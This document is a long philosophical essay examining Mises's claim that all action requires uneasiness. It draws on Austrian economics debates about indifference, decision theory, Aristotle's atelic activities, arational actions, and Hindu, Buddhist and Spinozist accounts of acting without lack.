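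In reply to the charge of triviality, Mises accepted that reasoning from concepts alone yields only tautologies, but said that the same is true of geometry. The concept of a right-angled triangle already contains Pythagoras's theorem, yet we still learn something from the theorem, because people can have a concept and be ignorant of much that follows from it. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, he also accepted that no experiment can refute the theories of praxeology, and he regarded this as a feature of the subject that philosophers of science had failed to understand.

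Mises was right that a truth can follow from definitions and still be informative. Pythagoras's theorem is informative because its proof is long and its result is surprising. Getting from "acts" to "is uneasy", in the formal sense, takes about one step, so if the claim is valuable, it must be as a starting point for longer arguments, such as those about cost and exchange. But no chain of deductions from a formal definition of uneasiness will lead to a conclusion about feelings, just as no proof from the definition of a triangle can establish a triangle's colour.

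Mises's successors disagree about what kind of truth his starting point is. The American economist Murray Rothbard, his best-known follower, denied that it was just a definition. According to Linsbichler (2024), in *What Rothbard could have done but did not do*, Rothbard required it to be absolutely true, impossible to imagine false, independent of historical evidence and "empirically meaningful". He thought that people know it by reflecting on their own experience. Applying this to uneasiness would return the argument to Locke's method and its difficulty, which is that a calm person may look inward and find no uneasiness.

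Linsbichler prefers to call the starting point true by convention. He thinks economists could have described behaviour in other terms, and should adopt the language of ends and means if it proves useful. He points out that discovering what follows from definitions can take intricate proofs. But he grants that very little follows from Mises's axiom without further premises, many of them empirical, and that one cannot use the axiom to determine whether a particular piece of behaviour is an action. He would probably treat Oliva Córdoba's two premises as partial definitions, whereas Oliva Córdoba thinks they express a proper grasp of concepts people already have.

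If Linsbichler is right, whether action involves uneasiness is only a question of which vocabulary serves economists better, so someone who speaks of preferences and never of uneasiness has made no mistake. That person might be mistaken if Oliva Córdoba is right, but he would need to show that "satisfied" ordinarily means "wanting nothing", and most people would call the woman by the fire satisfied.

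Other defenders put less weight on definitions. López and Esfeld (2025), in *The Social Sciences and the A Priori*, argue that the methods of empirical science cannot pick out actions, because seeing a movement as an intentional action requires taking a normative stance towards it. That would explain why an economist needs a concept of action before collecting data, but it leaves open whether dissatisfaction is part of that concept. A more conciliatory article, *Praxeology, Experimental Economics and the Process of Choice*, calls the action axiom incomplete because it sets aside how people come to their decisions, and draws on Friedrich Hayek and the experimental economist Vernon Smith to fill the gap. An admirer of Mises would probably find this position the most comfortable, since it keeps the formal claim and lets psychologists find out what motivates people.

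The formal claim has some use. Anyone who describes behaviour as an action should be able to say what it was for, and an economist who calls a buyer's behaviour irrational may have overlooked one of the buyer's ends, as the onlooker did with the walker. But both points require only the idea of an end, without any connection between ends and uneasiness.

### A formal system without uneasiness

In June 2026 Komendarczyk and colleagues tested how much of Mises's theory holds when every premise must be stated. They put its foundations into first-order logic, the standard formal language for reasoning about objects and the relations between them. The system has five sorts of object: actors, actions, ends, things and times. Its six basic relations specify who performs an action at a given time, which actions are available to an actor at that time, what end an action aims at, which things it uses,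 how an actor ranks ends at a time, and which times come before others.

At nine o'clock the woman by the fire can put on a log, to have a warm evening, or go on reading, to have an unbroken chapter. She puts on the log. Because she chose it while the other action was available, she has, under the system's rules, demonstrated a preference for the warm evening over the unbroken chapter, and an axiom requires her ranking to agree with that preference. The unbroken chapter is the end she gave up, which the system calls her opportunity cost, and the derivation doesn't mention how she felt.

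They use axioms of this sort to derive several of Mises's results, including that action has an opportunity cost and that time is scarce. They also uncover hidden assumptions. The law of diminishing marginal utility, which says that each further unit of a good serves a less urgent end, needs five premises beyond the basic system. They show that the basic axioms are consistent by using a model based on Robinson Crusoe, which they checked with the proof-checking program Lean 4.

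They summarise Mises's three conditions in the introduction but don't give them separate symbols, because doing so "would not affect any theorem here". Later they say that the ranking of ends captures the second condition, the image of something better, since an actor ranks imagined outcomes. The system has no counterpart for felt uneasiness or for the actor's belief that her action will work. They say that every action tacitly presupposes this belief, and that it would need an additional theory of belief.

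So a fair amount of Mises's economics does not depend on whether people are uneasy when they act, even though he presented uneasiness as one of the general conditions of action. It doesn't follow that people can act without uneasiness. The axioms do not contain the word "uneasy", so they would remain true if we added it to the system and supposed that every actor is always uneasy, or that none ever is. For the same reason, the computer check cannot support Mises's claim about uneasiness. It shows that the axioms can all be true together, but it is no evidence that they are true of people.

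The result changes if uneasiness means only that the actor ranks some available end below the one she pursues. The system then proves that she is uneasy whenever the actions open to her aim at more than one end. She performed one action when another with a different end was available, so she demonstrated a preference, and her ranking must agree with it. This is the simplest version of the formal claim, and it requires only that she chose between ends.

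This is not quite what Mises wrote, however. The woman ranks two futures, and neither is the room as it is now. The system cannot express that she thinks badly of her present state, which is how Komendarczyk and colleagues describe Mises's first condition. It also cannot represent the contented man in his hammock as at rest. They repeat Mises's statement that someone who lacks any of the three conditions does nothing, but under one of their axioms every actor performs some action at every moment.

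## The view that preferring acting to not acting is enough

In the formal system, the woman by the fire ranks a warm evening above an unbroken chapter, and her ranking doesn't depend on how the room is now. David Gordon also leaves out the present when he objects to Callahan that action requires discontent only with what would happen if one did nothing. He made the objection in *Hazlitt For Our Time* (The Mises Review, 2002), his review of Callahan's introduction to Austrian economics, *Economics for Real People*. In that book, Callahan had written that for completely satisfied people "any action could only make matters worse!"

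But an action can leave someone worse off than she is now and still much better off than she would have been without it. (The two men also disagreed about whether people can act if they know the future for certain.)

### Unease now and unease about now

In his article for the Mises Institute, Callahan replied that foreseen trouble necessarily causes unease in the present. He thought it was an abuse of language to say that someone could be completely at ease with a possible future and yet be moved to prevent it.

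Callahan is right that people only try to prevent futures they object to. But "at ease" usually means calm, and a man setting his alarm clock may be calm about the chance of oversleeping.

Writing on his website, the philosopher Roderick Long took Gordon's side on this point (*In a Blog's Stead*, 2003). He noticed that "present unease" could mean unease felt in the present or unease about the present. Callahan's example of stockpiling food shows at most that people feel unease in the present, but he needed unease about the present to refute Gordon. Callahan could reply that unease is unpleasant, so anyone who feels it has something to dislike about her present state. Long thought this was plausible when the person can't prevent the trouble she foresees, but he saw no reason why trouble she can easily prevent should spoil her happiness.

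Long's example is Catherine de' Medici walking down the street and whistling happily. She keeps whistling because she enjoys it, so she is acting to keep things as they are. Long considers whether she could still be called dissatisfied with the fact that her whistling is always about to stop unless she continues it. But this describes her present in terms of what would happen next if she did nothing, which is the same comparison Gordon makes.

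### What Mises wrote about the future

Gordon also criticised Mises, who he thought had uncharacteristically failed to distinguish the two kinds of discontent. But in the chapter of *Human Action* on time, Mises's wording is very close to Gordon's. He writes that action always aims to make future conditions better than they would be "without the interference of action", and he traces uneasiness to dissatisfaction with the conditions that would probably develop "if nothing were done to alter them".

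Later in the same paragraph, he says that people plan to turn "a less satisfactory present state into a more satisfactory future state", which again makes the comparison with the present. Other Austrians have also treated the two comparisons as one. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, in *Two Notes on Preference and Indifference*, describes an end as a state that a person prefers to "the actual (and impending) state of affairs". The woman by the fire feeds it to get a room that she prefers to the impending one, but not to the actual one.

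If the chapter on time gives Mises's considered view, he and Gordon agree about the baseline, but they may still disagree about the role of feeling. Mises says that dissatisfaction with the expected future causes uneasiness, which impels people to act. On his account, uneasiness comes between a person's low opinion of a future and her doing something about it. Gordon doesn't say whether his word "discontent" refers to a feeling, but his objection works equally well if the word refers only to a ranking. On that reading, nothing has to come between the ranking and the action.

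The other disagreement is about contented people. Mises infers that a perfectly contented man would not act, and that a god who acts must be discontented. Neither conclusion follows from what he says in the chapter on time, because someone can be perfectly content today and expect tomorrow to be worse unless she acts.

### The fire in numbers

Suppose the woman's room is worth 10 to her now. If she leaves the fire alone, it will be worth 4 in an hour. If she puts on a log, the room will be as warm as it is now, but the effort of getting up is worth -2 to her, so the result is worth 8. She can't have 10 again whatever she does, but she gets up because 8 is better than 4.

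A miserable man is at 2 and will stay there whatever he does. A contented woman is at 10 and would stay there if she did nothing, but she has seen how to reach 12.

| | Now | Later, without acting | Later, after acting | Reason to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman by the fire | 10 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Miserable man | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Contented woman | 10 | 10 | 12 | Yes |

In the table, the two women are equally well off now and the man is much worse off, yet only the women have a reason to act. Whether each person has a reason depends on whether acting leads to a better result than not acting. A low level of present satisfaction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for action.

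Mises could accept the table's entry for the miserable man, since he never thought uneasiness was sufficient for action. The man fails the third condition, because he doesn't expect acting to help. Mises could also deny that the contented woman is perfectly content, since she can imagine something better and knows how to get it.

He has no such answer about the woman by the fire. If 10 is the top of her scale, so that she cannot imagine a better room, she is as content with the present as anyone could be, but she still has a good reason to get up. Mises could say that perfect contentment includes confidence that things will stay good without effort. But then a perfectly contented person is just someone who expects to gain nothing by acting, and Gordon would agree that such a person has no reason to act.

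Dissatisfaction with the present may look so much like the cause of action because unhappy people often have more to gain by acting, as long as something they can do would help. On a scale that stops at 10, someone at 2 can gain eight points, while someone at 9 can gain only one. When nothing would help, as with the miserable man, an unhappy person doesn't have this reason to act.

Preferring an action to doing nothing is not quite enough to explain which action someone takes. Suppose the woman could also pull a blanket over her knees, which would leave her at 9. She still prefers putting on a log to doing nothing, but she reaches for the blanket. So she has to compare each action with everything else she could do, not only with doing nothing.

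### Choosing under risk

The example so far assumes the woman knows what will happen. Suppose instead that the log is damp. If it catches, she ends up at 8, as before. If it doesn't, the room stays cold and she has got up for nothing, which leaves her at 2.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, tells her to weight the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This sum is the expected utility of the action. If an action could lead to outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, and their probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, then

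EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

She should choose the option for which this number is highest. With an even chance of catching, the damp log gives her ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. This is more than the 4 she would get by doing nothing, so she should get up. The log is worth trying if its chance of catching is greater than one in three.

She could not have settled this by ranking the outcomes alone. Suppose a cold room were worth 6 to her instead of 4, with the other numbers unchanged. She would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but now she should stay in her chair, because 5 is less than 6. The philosopher Patrick Suppes explains in *Information processing and choice behavior* that the classical theory of ranked preferences requires people to know the consequences of their choices with certainty. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had begun to study choice without this assumption before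 the Second World War, but most theorists recognised the problem only after the war.

### Why the scale has no zero

The formula for expected utility contains no number for how things are now. It also has no special place for zero. Suppose we add the same constant c to the utility of every outcome. The expected utility of each option becomes

p₁(u₁ + c) + p₂(u₂ + c) + … + pₙ(uₙ + c) = EU + c

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every option goes up by the same amount, so whichever was best before is still best.

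If we take 100 away from all the woman's numbers, for example, the damp log is worth −95 and doing nothing is worth −96. The log is still worth one point more, so she should still get up. Nobody could tell from her choices whether 5 and 4 or −95 and −96 were her real utilities, because both sets of numbers describe the same preferences. The zero on a Celsius thermometer, where water freezes, is arbitrary in the same way. Moving it would not change which days are warmer than others.

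Someone who claims that people act only when their utility is below a certain level therefore has no basis for choosing that level. Any person can be above zero on one scale and below it on another, and both scales are equally correct.

This also affects the argument about baselines. Measuring everything from the present means subtracting 10 from each of the woman's numbers, so the present room scores 0, the untended room −6 and the tended room −2. Both futures are now losses, but she makes the same choice because −2 is better than −6. An economist may therefore use the present as a reference point if that is convenient, but it is a mistake to suppose that someone acts only when she can improve on it.

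The constant has to be added to every outcome, including that of doing nothing, because a bonus only for acting would change what people do. Adding a constant to the rewards of a machine-learning system is more complicated, since a system that finishes early may receive it fewer times. The argument also takes the utility of each outcome as given. If the woman hates losing comforts she has got used to, a cold room may be worth less to her because she was warm an hour ago. Her present situation then affects her choice by changing how she values the outcomes, but she still chooses by comparing them.

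People may well have a neutral point between feeling good and feeling bad, and none of this shows otherwise. But utilities represent preferences, so nobody could find that point by studying choices in this way. Locke could accept all of the mathematics and still maintain that in human beings a preference leads to action only by producing discomfort, though he could not say that a choice makes no sense without that discomfort.

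### Two identical logs

Suppose two equally dry logs lie in the basket, both within easy reach. Taking either would leave the woman at 8, and she takes the left one. Decision theorists would say that she weakly prefers the left log, meaning she ranks it at least as high as the right one, but doesn't strictly prefer it, because she doesn't rank it higher. She is indifferent between the two, and the rule of maximising expected utility permits her to take either.

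Austrian economists have found this hard to accept. Rothbard held that every action shows a strict preference, and that someone who is indifferent between two things "cannot and will not choose between them". An argument from Carl Menger, the founder of the Austrian school, which Gordon reports in The Mises Review, supports him. If two people would trade apples for oranges when they valued both equally, they would have no reason not to trade back, and they could go on trading forever. Gordon considers the reply that people don't reverse the trade because trading is a nuisance. But if the nuisance is enough to stop the second trade, it should have stopped the first one too.

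Menger's argument shows that indifference can't explain why people trade, but it leaves open whether they ever choose between things they value equally. The woman strictly prefers having a log on the fire, and once she has decided to get up, she has to take one of the logs.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1977), in *On Austrian methodology*, argued that Austrian economists need the concept of indifference for their own theory. Their law of diminishing marginal utility is about units of the same good, and two pounds of butter are units of the same good only if people don't care which of them they have. Nozick noted that Mises himself said that someone who has to give up one unit of a stock regards all the units as equally valuable. Yet the person gives up a particular unit, perhaps at random, without preferring to lose that one.

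Igor Wysocki, a Polish philosopher who defends the Austrian school, agrees that the law needs a separate account of what makes units the same. In *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, Wysocki (2021) points out that if "units of the same good" just meant "things the law holds for", the law would be true by definition and uninformative. Wysocki argues that units are the same for a particular person when that person is indifferent between them. Physical likeness doesn't make them the same, because a woman may value her engagement ring far above an identical ring from a stranger. Nozick had required everyone to be indifferent, which Wysocki thinks is too strict.

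### Three Austrian replies

Walter Block, an American economist, replied to Nozick in 1980 with the example of a man who owns 100 one-pound packs of butter and sells the 72nd. The man is indifferent among the packs until he acts, but by handing over the 72nd, he shows that he strictly prefers the other 99 to it.

Hoppe thought this was an improvised escape, since the butter has not changed and the seller has no reason to suddenly see one pack as different. His own solution depends on what the person takes herself to be doing. He borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle, who says that when he walks to Hyde Park he is also moving in the general direction of Patagonia and wearing out his shoes, but doesn't take himself to be doing either. Similarly, the seller takes himself to be exchanging a pack of butter for money. He has to sell some particular pack, but selling the 72nd was not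 part of his purpose. Hoppe's test is that a seller who really doesn't care which pack he sells will let the customer pick.

Hoppe applies the same reasoning to a mother who can save only one of her two drowning sons. If she pulls out Peter, she has shown that she would rather save one child than none, but not that she loves Peter more than Paul. But Block holds that she values Peter more, even if she closed her eyes and grabbed the nearest boy.

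Wysocki (2024), in *Rejoinder to Block on indifference*, objects that this leaves out her state of mind, which is strange for a school that explains behaviour by people's purposes. He also asks us to suppose that Block has three equally good apples and wants to eat one, give one to a friend and throw one as far as he can. If using one apple before another shows a preference between them, then only the order Block actually follows is right for him. But if the apples are equally good, all six orders must suit him equally well. So Block can't say both that the apples were units of the same good throughout and that using them revealed a ranking.

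In *Response to Wysocki's Rejoinder to Block on indifference*, Block (2024) insists that the seller was indifferent only until he had to select a pack. He asks what could count as evidence of a preference if taking one thing and leaving another does not. In the philosophical example of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two equal bales of hay. Block says that if it goes to the right, it prefers the right-hand bale, while Hoppe and Wysocki infer only that it would rather eat than starve. Block thinks they can't be sure even of that, since the donkey might be trying to kill itself by overeating.

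His question about evidence has a reasonable answer, though. A single sale doesn't show whether the seller cared which pack he sold, so we could offer him a penny to hand over the 71st instead. If he doesn't care, he will take the penny. If he turns it down, and then turns down slightly larger sums, he probably did have something against the 72nd.

Block also concedes that some features of an action express no preference. Wysocki had asked whether a customer who walks into a café left foot first thereby prefers that foot. Block says no, because the customer is unaware of which foot he used, so this part of his behaviour isn't purposeful. Block thinks the seller differs because he could tell you which pack he sold. But knowing afterwards which pack he picked up doesn't mean that he wanted to be rid of that one. Given this concession, Block needs a better reason for saying that the choice of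 pack expresses a preference.

### When acting and not acting are equally good

Hoppe's solution works well for the two logs because the woman has a third, worse option, which is to have neither on the fire. She strictly prefers having one of them on the fire to that, and there is nothing more to explain. The case is harder if getting up is so much trouble that feeding the fire would leave her at 4, the same as if she stayed in her chair. Suppose she shrugs and gets up.

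Wysocki says that anyone who believed an action would leave her no better off than not acting would refrain from it. But if she expects to be equally well off either way, she has no more reason to refrain than to act. And if deliberately refraining is also an action, as Mises thought, then she acts either way, without gaining anything over the alternative.

Defenders of strict preference could say that she wants to settle the question and go back to her book, so she prefers either option to dithering. That is often true, and it is presumably why a sensible donkey between two equal piles of hay would eat. But she may have acted without dithering, by tossing a coin at once or by getting up out of habit while thinking that staying put would have been just as good.

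Another possible reply is Manuel García's view, in *A Brief Note on Indifference*, that only preferences among ends matter for understanding action and that nobody can be indifferent between ends. This would rule the case out, but it is hard to see why someone could not value a warm room and an undisturbed evening equally.

Hudik's *A Note on Nozick’s Problem* (2011) shows how to keep a strict ranking by including the indifference in the description of the options. The woman then ranks "one log or the other" above "no log". In the harder case, the combined option would have to be "feed the fire or don't", which covers everything she could do and so leaves no alternative for her to prefer it to.

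It seems better to accept that people sometimes act on weak preference alone. O'Neill's *Choice and Indifference* (2010) recommends this to the Austrians because requiring strict preference cannot account for decisions in which two actions are equally good and nothing is better. If so, Gordon's condition is slightly too strong. The woman who shrugs and gets up isn't discontented with what would have happened otherwise. Rationality requires only that an agent not rank what she does below anything else she could have done.

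Such ties may be rare, and a draught or a penny is enough to break one. Weak preference also explains less. It explains why getting up was sensible for her, but we would need to know about the coin or the habit to explain why she got up instead of staying in her chair. People usually do something because of what they hope to gain, and when they do, they strictly prefer doing it to not doing it.

### Motivation without suffering

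So far the numbers have represented preferences, not feelings, but some people suspect that a preference without any feeling behind it would never lead anyone to act. The British philosopher David Pearce has proposed a way for people to have motivating feelings without suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he published online in 1995, he argued that people should eventually use biotechnology to abolish suffering altogether. One worry is that they would then do nothing, like Mises's contented man. Pearce answers that differences in well-being, which he calls gradients of bliss, could still guide them. Someone might feel wonderful when things go well and merely good when they go badly, and she could take the drop as a sign that something needs attention.

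Suppose the woman's numbers now measure how she feels, and everything below zero is suffering. She is at 10 and expects to be at 4 without the log and 8 with it. Another woman, who is in constant pain, is at −10 and expects to be at −16 without the log and −12 with it. Both gain four points by getting up. If people respond only to the difference, both will get up, although the first woman never suffers and the second suffers all evening.

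Whether people respond only to the difference is a factual question, and the argument about adding a constant can't answer it because that argument was about utilities. Feelings might work differently. A fall from 10 to 4 might hurt because it is a fall, in which case the person would not really be at 4. Small differences in pleasure might also be too easy to ignore. Pain makes a person take her hand off a hot stove at once, and it is not obvious that feeling slightly less wonderful would. Locke would have had a similar doubt, since he thought that people with a moderate amount of good are usually content not to pursue greater goods.

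Leibniz's example of appetite is more encouraging for Pearce, because it suggests that at least some comfortable states already move people to act. But appetite is mild and not urgent, and Pearce needs gradients of pleasure to move people to act in emergencies too. The rare people who feel little pain or anxiety provide some evidence about whether such gradients could do this.

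## The view that one can act while lacking nothing

David Gordon's condition still requires an agent to think that things would go worse if she did nothing. Some philosophers and religious writers describe people, or gods, who act although they lack nothing and expect to gain nothing. The usual reply is that such an agent still prefers doing the thing to not doing it. That is often true, but Mises also claimed that the agent is uneasy and pictures a better state that her action will help to bring about. So even if the agent has a preference, a case can count against the claim that action requires felt dissatisfaction, or the claim that people always aim at a separate future state.

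### Activities that are complete at every moment

Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, and once she has built it she is no longer building. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle calls such processes movements, and he includes learning and losing weight among them. He thinks they are all incomplete, because each aims at something it does not yet contain and stops on reaching it. Seeing is different, since anyone who is seeing a thing has already seen it. The same is true of thinking, understanding and living well, and Aristotle calls all of these actualities. A person who is living well doesn't have to wait until later to have lived well.

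Kieran Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, reaches a similar idea through the breakdown of the British philosopher John Stuart Mill. At twenty, Mill, who had devoted himself to reforming the world, asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for happened at that instant, and realised that he would not. Setiya thinks Mill's life had shown him nothing worth doing except relieving suffering, so success would have left him with nothing to do. Mill found a remedy in Wordsworth's poems, which gave him pleasures with "no connexion with struggle or imperfection". Aristotle, too, ranked contemplation above politics and war, which respond to trouble. On the view Setiya finds in both men, some activities must still be worth doing even if all our troubles were over, though Mises's contented man would do none of them.

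Setiya calls an activity telic if it aims at a final state that completes it, like walking home, and atelic if it doesn't, like simply walking. (Aristotle lists walking among the movements, perhaps because he was thinking of walking somewhere.) In *How Schopenhauer’s Thought Can Illuminate a Midlife Crisis*, Setiya writes that the value of atelic activities is "realised here and now". A review of his 2017 book *Midlife* adds that people engaged in atelic activities therefore do not feel deprived in the way Schopenhauer's theory implies.

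Suppose the woman by the fire is reading for pleasure and doesn't care when she finishes the chapter. She may not be thinking about the next minute of reading at all, though Plato would point out that she does not yet have it, and Locke would add that she fears losing it. If she isn't thinking about it, she carries on without feeling dissatisfied and without aiming at a state that her reading will produce later. She does prefer reading to stopping, as she would notice if the telephone rang.

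Aristotle's distinction is less helpful in explaining how she started reading. Before she opened the book, she wanted to be reading but wasn't. Reading was then a future state, different from her present one, though the difference need not have bothered her.

### Mises's exception for genius

Mises himself described people who act for the sake of the activity. Callahan's article for the Mises Institute quotes him as saying that the work of a creative genius is "outside the orbit of ordinary human action". Unlike ordinary workers, who labour for a result, the genius works for the sake of creating.

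The genius is still uneasy. In the same part of *Human Action*, Mises describes creating as agony for him and says that he takes the hard path without considering how to make his life pleasant. But if Mises is right about the genius's incentive, the genius isn't working to get rid of his uneasiness, and he could probably have done that better by giving up. So either uneasiness is not always the incentive to act, or a composer who spends two years on a symphony has not been acting.

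Callahan tries to limit the exception to an artist's first conception of a work, which he compares to a daydream. He cites the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who wrote of a kind of thinking in which people merely contemplate images and delight in them. Callahan says that once the artist picks up a pen and chooses between a novel and a short story, he is acting like anyone else. This is a sensible account of inspiration, which people do not choose. But Mises was describing why the genius produces things, and that includes the long work of writing them. It is also unclear why only geniuses should qualify, since a bad pianist may play every evening for the sake of playing.

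The genius prefers his work to an easier life, and presumably has an image of what he wants to make. His case counts against the claim that relief from uneasiness is always the incentive to act, but not against the rest of Mises's account.

### Practices instead of final goals

In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, Peli Grietzer argues that "rational people don't have goals". He is writing about how to design AI systems but begins with how people reason in mathematics, art and friendship. He calls these "practices", meaning networks of actions, skills and standards that sustain and develop themselves. He thinks a rational action belongs to a practice roughly as a note belongs to a melody, so it makes little sense to ask whether the action is a means or an end.

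His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who holds that the best mathematics builds on earlier good work and leads to more of it. Grietzer thinks it would be artificial to treat this as a theory of means, with each proof valuable because of the proofs that follow. A mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing it well, and Grietzer generalises this into the formula "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about science in this way will not spread a true theory by bribery or forged data, even if that would work faster.

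Grietzer gives a rule for choosing in this way. Take kindness. Let k(a) be how kind an action a is, and let K(a) be the total kindness to expect from the agent's later actions if she does a. She chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) = f(k(a)) + g(K(a))

where f and g both have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can contribute between 0 and 10 points and g between 0 and 3. A very kind action that scores 9 on f then beats a cruel one that scores 2, however much future kindness the cruelty would make possible, because the cruel action can reach only 5 in total. A slightly less kind action, with 8 points from f and 3 from g, still beats one with 9 and 1.

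An agent who follows this rule ranks her options and takes the best, so she has preferences. Grietzer accepts this, and says in a note that one can still describe such reasoning as maximising expected utility, although the utility function will look unnatural. But he rejects the picture of an agent who values an outcome on its own and then looks for the best way to get it.

Part of Mises's second condition is therefore in doubt, since it may be impossible to describe the better state the agent has in mind without mentioning how she gets there. But she still looks ahead, because the formula includes later kindness. Grietzer can also accept that people have ordinary goals, such as proving a lemma by Friday. His argument also allows his mathematician to be dissatisfied, for example if a gap in her proof keeps her awake at night.

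### Jumping for joy

Rosalind Hursthouse argued in "Arational Actions" (1991) that people often act intentionally but for no reason, as when a football fan jumps up and down when her team scores. Her other examples include rumpling someone's hair out of love, kicking a door in anger, and covering one's face in the dark out of shame. According to Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, Hursthouse counts an action as arational if the agent did it intentionally, did not do it for a reason, and would not have done it without being in the grip of an emotion.

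Hursthouse attacked Davidson's view that a desire and a belief about means explain every intentional action. She argued that the fan did not think of jumping as a means to anything, though she did not deny that the fan wanted to jump.

Many of these emotions are unpleasant, so Mises could say that the man who kicks the door is trying to get rid of his anger. Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, thinks this misdescribes the action. Kicking the door may relieve the anger without being done for that purpose. Grief is an even clearer case. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, discuss Hursthouse's example of a widower who rolls around in his dead wife's clothes. They also report Sabine Döring's observation that a grieving person may have nothing to aim at, because nothing he could do would undo the death. The widower is deeply dissatisfied, but he is not trying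 to change what dissatisfies him.

The fan is a better counterexample to felt dissatisfaction because she is delighted. She does not jump to become happier or to make the goal count. Mises might answer that jumping is a reflex, like blushing. But people usually have some control over it, and she would probably stay in her seat if watching on her phone in a library. Bennett adds that people learn many of these gestures, including the different ways men and women express joy. If her jump is an action, someone can act without feeling dissatisfied and without aiming at any state beyond the action itself.

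Michael Smith, who defends Davidson's kind of explanation, in effect gave the standard reply that the widower wants to roll around in the clothes and believes he can do so just by doing what he is doing. Similarly, the fan would rather jump than sit still. Smith admitted that we learn very little from this unless we also mention the emotion, and Bennett objects that it only leaves us asking why anyone would want to do such a thing.

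Bennett's own explanation is that people sometimes act to do justice to a situation. When his grandfather died, he and his brothers chose to carry the coffin rather than leave it to the undertaker's staff. He considers several purposes this might have served, such as pleasing their mother or showing others that they belonged to the family. But he thinks one important reason was that carrying the coffin was a fitting way to honour their grandfather. On this account, the brothers had a good reason to prefer carrying it that did not depend on achieving anything further.

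Scarantino and Nielsen go further and think emotions can cause actions directly, without a desire and a belief in between. They compare some outbursts to the displaced behaviour of animals whose urges are blocked. If they are right, a person may have a preference that does not explain the action.

Preference may even be absent. Bennett mentions people who destroy something they love in a fit of temper. Suppose a man throws his favourite cup at the wall while thinking clearly that it would be better not to. If preferring means judging one thing better than another, he prefers keeping the cup and throws it anyway. A defender can say that he must have wanted to throw it more, since he did. That is reasonable if preferring means being more strongly inclined, but if the throw is the only evidence of the inclination, the reply has the same triviality problem as Mises's claim. The case therefore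 shows that someone can act without judging the act better than the alternative. But it gives little support to the view that people can act while lacking nothing, because the man is furious.

### For no particular reason

Other purposeless actions involve no emotion. A student doodles in the margin during a lecture, and when her neighbour asks why, she answers, "No particular reason." In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe explained intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She held that the question still applies when it gets an answer like the student's, just as the question of how much money you have in your pocket still applies when the answer is "none". To reject the question, the student would have to say something like "I didn't realise I was doing that."

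Anscombe's test distinguishes idle actions from tics better than asking whether the person had a further purpose. The man who opened a window without wanting air, a view or exercise may have known what he was doing and been able to stop. If so, he acted intentionally by her test. His action fits the definition of action as behaviour aimed at an end only if we count opening the window as his end, and that end is not a better state that the action brings about.

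The student may have preferred doodling to keeping her pen still, perhaps because it was slightly more amusing. But she may have been indifferent, like the woman who shrugs and gets up although staying in her chair would be just as good. If so, she feels no dissatisfaction and doesn't rank keeping her pen still below doodling, so she needs only a weak preference to act.

### Acting without attachment to results

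In the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight a battle against his own relatives and teachers. His charioteer, the god Krishna, tells him to do his duty without making its results his motive, and to remain the same in success and failure. Krishna also warns him against becoming attached to doing nothing. He gives himself as an example (3.22–25). He says he has nothing in the three worlds that he needs to do or has yet to obtain, but he keeps acting because the worlds would fall into ruin if he stopped. The wise, he says, should work as hard as ignorant people do, but without attachment and with the wish to hold the world together.

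This teaching contradicts Mises's claim that a being with nothing left to gain would not act. But it does not remove ends. Krishna prefers a world that holds together to one that falls apart, and the wise wish for the same thing. Arjuna could not fight well without caring where his arrows went. Similarly, a surgeon may choose each instrument because it is best for the patient, yet be able to accept the patient's death calmly if she has done everything properly. She still prefers success but has given up an emotional need for it.

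Some readers take Krishna to mean that Arjuna should fight simply because it is his duty as a warrior. Fighting would then be like carrying the coffin, the right thing to do whatever came of it. Even so, Arjuna would be choosing to do his duty rather than abandon it.

Buddhists face a more difficult version of the question. According to the second of the Buddha's four noble truths, craving is the origin of suffering, and someone who reaches full awakening has no craving left. Yet in the early texts the Buddha walks, eats, argues and teaches for about forty-five years after his awakening. In one discourse he is at first inclined not to teach, because people would find the doctrine hard and the effort would only tire him. A god begs him to reconsider, and he changes his mind after looking over the world with compassion.

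Buddhist writers explain this by separating craving from the wish to do something, which they often call by the Pali word *chanda*. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa defined *chanda* as the desire to act, and compared it to the mind stretching out a hand towards its object. Unlike craving, this desire need not cling to its object. So someone without craving can still want to teach and prefer teaching to keeping silent. This is the standard reply again, now given by Buddhist writers themselves.

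The Buddha still feels discomfort in the texts. In one, he asks a disciple to take over a talk because his back hurts and he wants to rest it. In the comparison of the two arrows, an ordinary person in pain suffers both from the bodily pain and from his distress about it, while a trained disciple suffers only from the bodily pain. Mises's description fits the Buddha well when he lies down to rest his back, but it need not fit him when he teaches out of compassion, since he can want people to be free of suffering without being distressed himself.

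Neither tradition proves that such people exist. The texts describe an ideal, and nobody can now check what the Buddha felt. But the description is coherent, which is enough to challenge Mises's claim that the concept of action rules such people out.

### A perfect being

In the appendix to the first part of his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza argued that a God who lacks nothing could not act for the sake of an end. He reasoned that anyone who acts for an end wants something he lacks, so a God with purposes would be imperfect, and he concluded that God has none. In his view, everything follows from God's nature by necessity, much as it follows from the nature of a triangle that its angles add up to two right angles.

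Mises started from nearly the same premise, writing in *Human Action* that "an acting being is discontented and therefore not almighty." He argued that an almighty being would have no reason to act repeatedly, because it would have removed all its discontent at once, and no need to choose between means, because any means would serve any end. Spinoza kept God perfect by denying that God has purposes, while Mises concluded that human concepts cannot grasp an almighty being at all.

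Mises's argument about power shows less than he wanted. One act may be enough for a god who wants a single condition to hold, but if he wants a long history in which each generation is free to respond to the last, acting many times may be part of what he wants. Callahan suggests that a god might have removed all his uneasiness in one act that human beings perceive as many.

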